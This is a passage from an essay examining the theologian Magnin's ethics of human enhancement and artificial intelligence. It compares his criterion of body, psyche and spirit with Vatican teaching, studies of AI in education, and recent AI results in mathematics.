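Much of the charge of resignation fails because Magnin approves of repair. He celebrates bionic arms and is open to brain implants, so he isn't telling people to accept their lot. He also agrees with Ferry that biology takes us only so far and that our fulfilment lies ahead, though they disagree about what we should become. De Lorgeril draws a further reply from the theologian Henri de Lubac, who noted that Prometheus rebelled against pagan gods who stood for fate. De Lubac wanted a "Christian Prometheus" to keep pushing fate back.

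Approving of repair doesn't answer Alexandre on death, however, or Bostrom and Ord on how much life is enough. To answer them, Magnin would need a firm line between repair and augmentation, which is hard to find. A vaccine gives a healthy person defences that nature didn't supply, and almost everyone calls it medicine. The anthropologist Derian argues in *L'homme augmenté existe déjà* that augmented humans already exist. Bioethicists have long discussed two boys who will both grow to 160 centimetres, one because a tumour has left him deficient in growth hormone and the other because his parents are very short. Hormone treatment would count as repair for the first boy and augmentation for the second, yet without it both face the same life as short men.

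The line is still useful for identifying who has the most urgent claim on a scarce treatment. It also makes clear that a company selling implants to healthy people doesn't earn the moral credit of treating the paralysed motorcyclist. But it can't separate good technologies from bad ones, and Magnin doesn't consistently use it that way, since he accepts some augmentations.

Ageing is the hardest case for Magnin. If treating dementia is repair, slowing the bodily decline that makes dementia likely looks like repair too, and a drug that did so might add decades to a life. Magnin clearly rejects the wish never to die, but he gives no reason to refuse such a drug.

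## What does Magnin think AI can and cannot replace?

In the cyborg essay, Magnin writes that one important ethical criterion is whether the use of a technology respects and promotes the unity and harmony of body, psyche and spirit. He needs such a criterion because the line between repair and augmentation doesn't separate good technologies from bad ones. The criterion applies to uses, so the same brain implant could meet it for one person but not for another.

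Respecting the unity of a person and promoting it are different demands. A dental filling respects that unity because it does no damage, but it hardly promotes it. Requiring a technology to do both would rule out many harmless and useful things, though nearly everything would pass if respect were enough. Magnin doesn't say how strict he means to be, but his examples give some idea.

### The test at work

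Magnin's view of the device that stimulates a student's memory before an exam depends on how the student uses it. He accepts it if the student remembers more and also learns to stand back from the material, but not if the student uses it to avoid thinking, even if the mark goes up. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he welcomes such aids provided they develop the "power to be oneself".

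Astronaut training clearly combines technical performance with work on inner life, but it's a convenient example because the mission itself gives the space agency a reason to look after the psyche. Sport is a harder example. Magnin mentions the temptation of doping, and says that one day's performance isn't enough because an athlete has to manage the highs and lows of a whole career.

Personalised medicine means fitting treatment to a patient's genes and other data. In his 2017 article, Magnin wants doctors to keep using the data but to stop treating such medicine as essentially a matter of managing data. He wants them to fit it into a balanced view of the person, as he thinks palliative-care staff already do. Software might work out which drug will best control a dying man's pain, but a nurse would have to ask him whether he would accept more pain to stay awake for his daughter's visit.

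Good evidence supports this example. In 2010 Jennifer Temel and colleagues published a trial of 151 patients with advanced lung cancer. About half received palliative care alongside the usual treatment, starting soon after diagnosis. They reported a better quality of life and less depression than the others, and typically lived almost three months longer. Later trials have supported the gain in quality of life more consistently than the gain in survival. The 2010 trial didn't isolate the spiritual side of care, so it supports two of Magnin's three dimensions.

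Magnin attaches conditions even to improvements he welcomes. The people who introduce them must weigh the risks and keep checking brain implants in particular. Users need psychological support to make the change part of their lives and deal with its side effects. Access shouldn't be limited to a few people, and he hopes that those with economic and political power will find ways to widen it. He wonders whether this is "total utopia" or wisdom. He also asks, without answering, where international regulation should come from.

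### What Magnin has said about AI

Magnin has written much less about AI than about biotechnology, and his known statements on it come from articles, lectures and training sessions, not interviews. The most recent is "Introduction à l'IA en Église" (introduction to AI in the Church), a session he gave for the French bishops' conference on 27 January 2026. A diocesan magazine article, Chrétiens en Morbihan's *Face aux défis posés par l’intelligence artificielle, que répondent les chrétiens ?* (2026), credits the session for its description of *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence. The article describes the note as helping readers judge what AI is, what it can do, its limits and the responsibilities it brings. This shows which document Magnin was teaching from, but not where he would set the limits himself.

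In 2025 Magnin published "Le développement de l'IA est-il compatible avec l'écologie intégrale ?" in the *Revue d'Éthique et de Théologie Morale*. Integral ecology is Pope Francis's term for treating damage to nature and injustice to people as one problem. Amo Usanos and Farrugia (2026), in *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age*, cite the article for its criticism of idolatrous, transhumanist and technocratic thinking and for its social and ecological ethics. The question in the title matters for Magnin's test because a chatbot might only benefit a student and still run on a data centre that strains a town's water supply. The criterion in the cyborg essay can just about cover such harm, because it places body, psyche and spirit "in their ecosystems".

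Magnin's position is clearest in the abstract of *Quelques repères de la pensée sociale chrétienne devant la révolution numérique* (2024), which contrasts digital technosciences that reduce the human being to a machine with life sciences that reveal human complexity. He draws from this contrast some "fundamental differences" between human and artificial intelligence, though the abstract doesn't list them. He had lectured in Strasbourg under almost the same title in September 2023, according to the programme for *Le christianisme à l’heure du numérique* (École théologique du soir, 2023).

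In the abstract, Magnin also refines the biological argument and now writes of interactions between biology, psyche and "spiritual practice". Researchers can study a practice, such as prayer or meditation, in a way that they can't study an openness to God. But evidence that meditation changes the brain doesn't show that openness to God does, since atheists can also meditate.

### Handing over and helping

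Any division of labour between people and AI therefore has to be inferred from Magnin's test and from what he says about other machines. He seems most willing to let a machine take over a bodily function or a calculation. He describes with approval an artificial eye in which a computer processes input from a camera and distance sensors and sends it to the brain through electrodes. He could hardly object, then, to AI that searches a genome for dangerous mutations, since doing that by hand doesn't help anyone grow as a person.

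For Magnin, AI may assist where the person still has something of their own to do. *La révolution de l'IA, un défi éthique et démocratique* (2026), the proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Catholic social forum Semaines sociales de France, contains a good example. Opening the meeting, Isabelle de Gaulmyn spoke of a boy with Down's syndrome, whom she called Jimmy. His father had told her that AI made the boy's life easier and helped him gain autonomy, each step a small victory. Magnin did not speak there, but this use of AI would easily pass his test.

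The exam student is a harder case with AI than with a memory device, because a chatbot can do the thinking as well as the remembering. In *Magnifica humanitas*, his encyclical (a formal teaching letter) of May 2026, Leo XIV warns that quick and easy answers may extinguish the desire to ask questions, and says that teaching people to use AI includes teaching them when not to. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested something close to this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than their classmates on the practice problems, but 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Both versions used the same underlying model, so how much thinking they left to the pupil mattered a great deal, as Magnin's test would suggest.

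### What nobody else can do for a person

Magnin thinks AI cannot replace what goes into becoming a self, such as taking charge of one's life, savouring it and working on one's weaknesses. AI cannot replace much of this because nobody else, including a brother or a priest, can savour a person's life for them.

Zundel's idea that people become themselves by giving as well as receiving gives Magnin a reason to doubt that a machine could completely fill roles in which one person helps another to grow, such as teacher, nurse or friend. A lonely teenager, for example, may receive a lot from a chatbot, but the chatbot doesn't need anything the teenager could give back.

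I think that's a reasonable worry about a life with only chatbots in it, but it's a weaker objection to AI filling any single role. People also receive a great deal from authors who died centuries ago and need nothing from their readers. If a reader can learn about herself from Augustine's *Confessions*, she might also do so from a conversation with an AI, and she can still give to other people.

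### Magnin and the Vatican

Magnin's views are close to those in the official documents, with some differences. In *Antiqua et nova*, two Vatican departments, the Dicastère pour la Doctrine de la foi and the Dicastère pour la Culture et l'Éducation, object to the word "intelligence" because in AI it refers to functions, whereas human intelligence belongs to the whole person. Magnin similarly objects to reducing living things to functions. In a passage that Chrétiens en Morbihan quotes, the departments conclude that AI should complement human intelligence and not replace its richness.

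However, the note relies mainly on the traditional pair of body and soul, whereas Magnin uses three terms. His division raises the question of whether a copied psyche would bring a spirit with it. That question doesn't arise in the same form if thought and openness to God belong to one soul, which is an advantage of the traditional pair.

Leo XIV goes further on access than Magnin did in 2017. In a passage reproduced by yonne.catholique.fr, a French diocesan website, he counts patents, algorithms, digital platforms and data among the goods meant for everyone, and objects when a few people hold them without adequate sharing. Magnin asks only that access not be reserved for a few. A company could meet that condition by giving everyone a free chatbot while keeping the control the Pope objects to.

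Magnin and Leo are closest on weakness. *La grandeur de la personne humaine face aux promesses de l’IA* (2026), a Church summary of the encyclical from catechese.catholique.fr, quotes Leo's remark that an algorithm's error is something to correct, while a person's error can begin a profound change. Magnin had already called weakness a possible place of growth. The remark is too simple as a description of machines, because engineers train a neural network by using its errors to adjust connections throughout it. It works better as a remark about conscience. Retraining a network doesn't require remorse, but a nurse who gives the wrong dose may be ashamed, apologise to the family and become a different kind of nurse.

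### Limits on performance

Many people define the limits of AI by naming something it can't do, and such claims have held up poorly in 2026. In *L'Intelligence Artificielle*, a set of slides on the Cambrai diocese's media site, Dufay (2026) says that AI systems can't think abstractly or carry a method from one context to another. Dufay, not Magnin, makes these claims, and they were out of date within months.

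In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a proof by OpenAI's AI of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard questions. Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Inventing such a construction seems to be a clear example of abstraction.

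The same evidence challenges Magnin's view of creativity, which he lists among the things a "simplified" human made of high-performing functions would lose. If creativity means producing something new and valuable, a system built for performance can have it. Magnin could reply that he means something else, since in the passage on Zundel a person becomes creative by giving himself. No theorem refutes that, but the reply makes creativity a matter of freedom and relationship, so he would have to drop any suggestion that a being built for performance must be less inventive.

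The same distinction applies to the "fundamental differences" that the 2024 abstract mentions but does not name. Any that concern what AI can discover or produce are doubtful, but those that concern what a person is may still hold.

### Experience, relationship and responsibility

Loupia (2026), in *Le pape Léon XIV fustige l’art généré par IA*, reports that Leo XIV regards an artist's work and an image generated by statistical calculation as different in nature. On this view, a better image generator wouldn't remove the difference.

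Performance also doesn't show whether a machine experiences anything. A machine's proof of a conjecture can be correct whether or not the machine found it beautiful. On 30 October 2026 the Pope told a group of AI experts that machines are "tools, not persons", according to Noovo Info's *Les agents d’IA sont «des outils, pas des personnes»* (2026). Loupia also mentions a report that the AI company Anthropic had tried to change the Pope's mind about AI consciousness. Neither mathematical feats by machines nor the objection that these are only mathematical feats can settle whether he is right.

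Relationship is partly performance, since a machine can produce kind words. Yidan Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that people felt more heard by AI-written replies than by human ones, but less heard once they learned that a reply came from an AI. So people care who is speaking as well as what they hear. Magnin would expect that, though it may partly be a prejudice that fades as people get used to AI.

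I find Magnin's side strongest on responsibility, although the Pope states the case best. In his message to the 2025 meeting, which Semaines sociales de France printed, Leo sees a grave risk in delegating decisions that affect people's lives to algorithms. If software diagnoses cancer better than doctors do, that's a good reason to use it, because more patients will die if we insist on the doctor's judgement. But accuracy doesn't make anyone answerable to the patient. A hospital can rely on a program as it relies on its laboratory, provided that somebody answers for the decision to do so. That person may have to answer for diagnoses that they didn't make and couldn't have made as accurately.
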